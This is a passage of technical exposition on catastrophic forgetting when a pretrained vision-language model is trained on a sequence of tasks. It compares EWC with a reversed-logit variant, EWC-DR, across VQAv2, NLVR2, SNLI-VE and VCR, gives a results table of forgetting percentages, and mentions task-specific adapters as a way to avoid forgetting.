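Liu and Chang tested EWC-DR, their version of EWC with reversed logits, on a pretrained model that takes images and text. They call the experiment instruction tuning and follow a benchmark that Srinivasan, Chang and colleagues introduced in *CLiMB* (2022). The model learned four tasks in order: answering questions about images (VQAv2), judging whether a statement about two photographs is true (NLVR2), deciding whether an image supports a sentence (SNLI-VE), and using common sense to choose among four answers (VCR).

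The measure of forgetting is the share of a task's accuracy above the starting level that the model later loses:

$$\text{forgetting}=\frac{\text{accuracy after the task}-\text{final accuracy}}{\text{accuracy after the task}-\text{starting level}}.$$

The starting level for NLVR2 is 50%, the accuracy of guessing. With EWC, accuracy fell from 72.85% to 52.13%, so forgetting was $20.72/22.85$, or about 91%. The table gives the results for the three earlier tasks in per cent.

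| Task | EWC: after the task | EWC: at the end | EWC: forgetting | EWC-DR: after the task | EWC-DR: at the end | EWC-DR: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 67.89 | 18.70 | 72.46 | 67.72 | 33.61 | 50.37 |
| NLVR2 | 72.85 | 52.13 | 90.66 | 72.77 | 66.51 | 27.48 |
| SNLI-VE | 74.60 | 41.84 | 79.39 | 74.58 | 50.86 | 57.52 |

EWC-DR forgot less than EWC on all three tasks and learned the final task about as well, scoring 59.4% against 59.3%. Changing the importance estimates can therefore protect a pretrained network without making it noticeably worse at learning. As in the image experiments, part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

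The experiment provides little evidence about how well the model separates classes from different tasks, because the benchmark gives every task its own output layer. For an NLVR2 example, the model chooses only between "true" and "false", without comparing them with the 3,129 possible answers in VQAv2. Training on later tasks can reduce accuracy by changing the shared layers, but an answer from a later task can't outscore the right one.

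When the task identity is available, giving each task its own small module avoids even the remaining 27% of forgetting. Srinivasan and colleagues trained separate adapters for each task, which added 3–4% to the parameter count per task, and froze the rest of the encoder. Training on later tasks did not change the earlier tasks' adapters, so the model forgot nothing.
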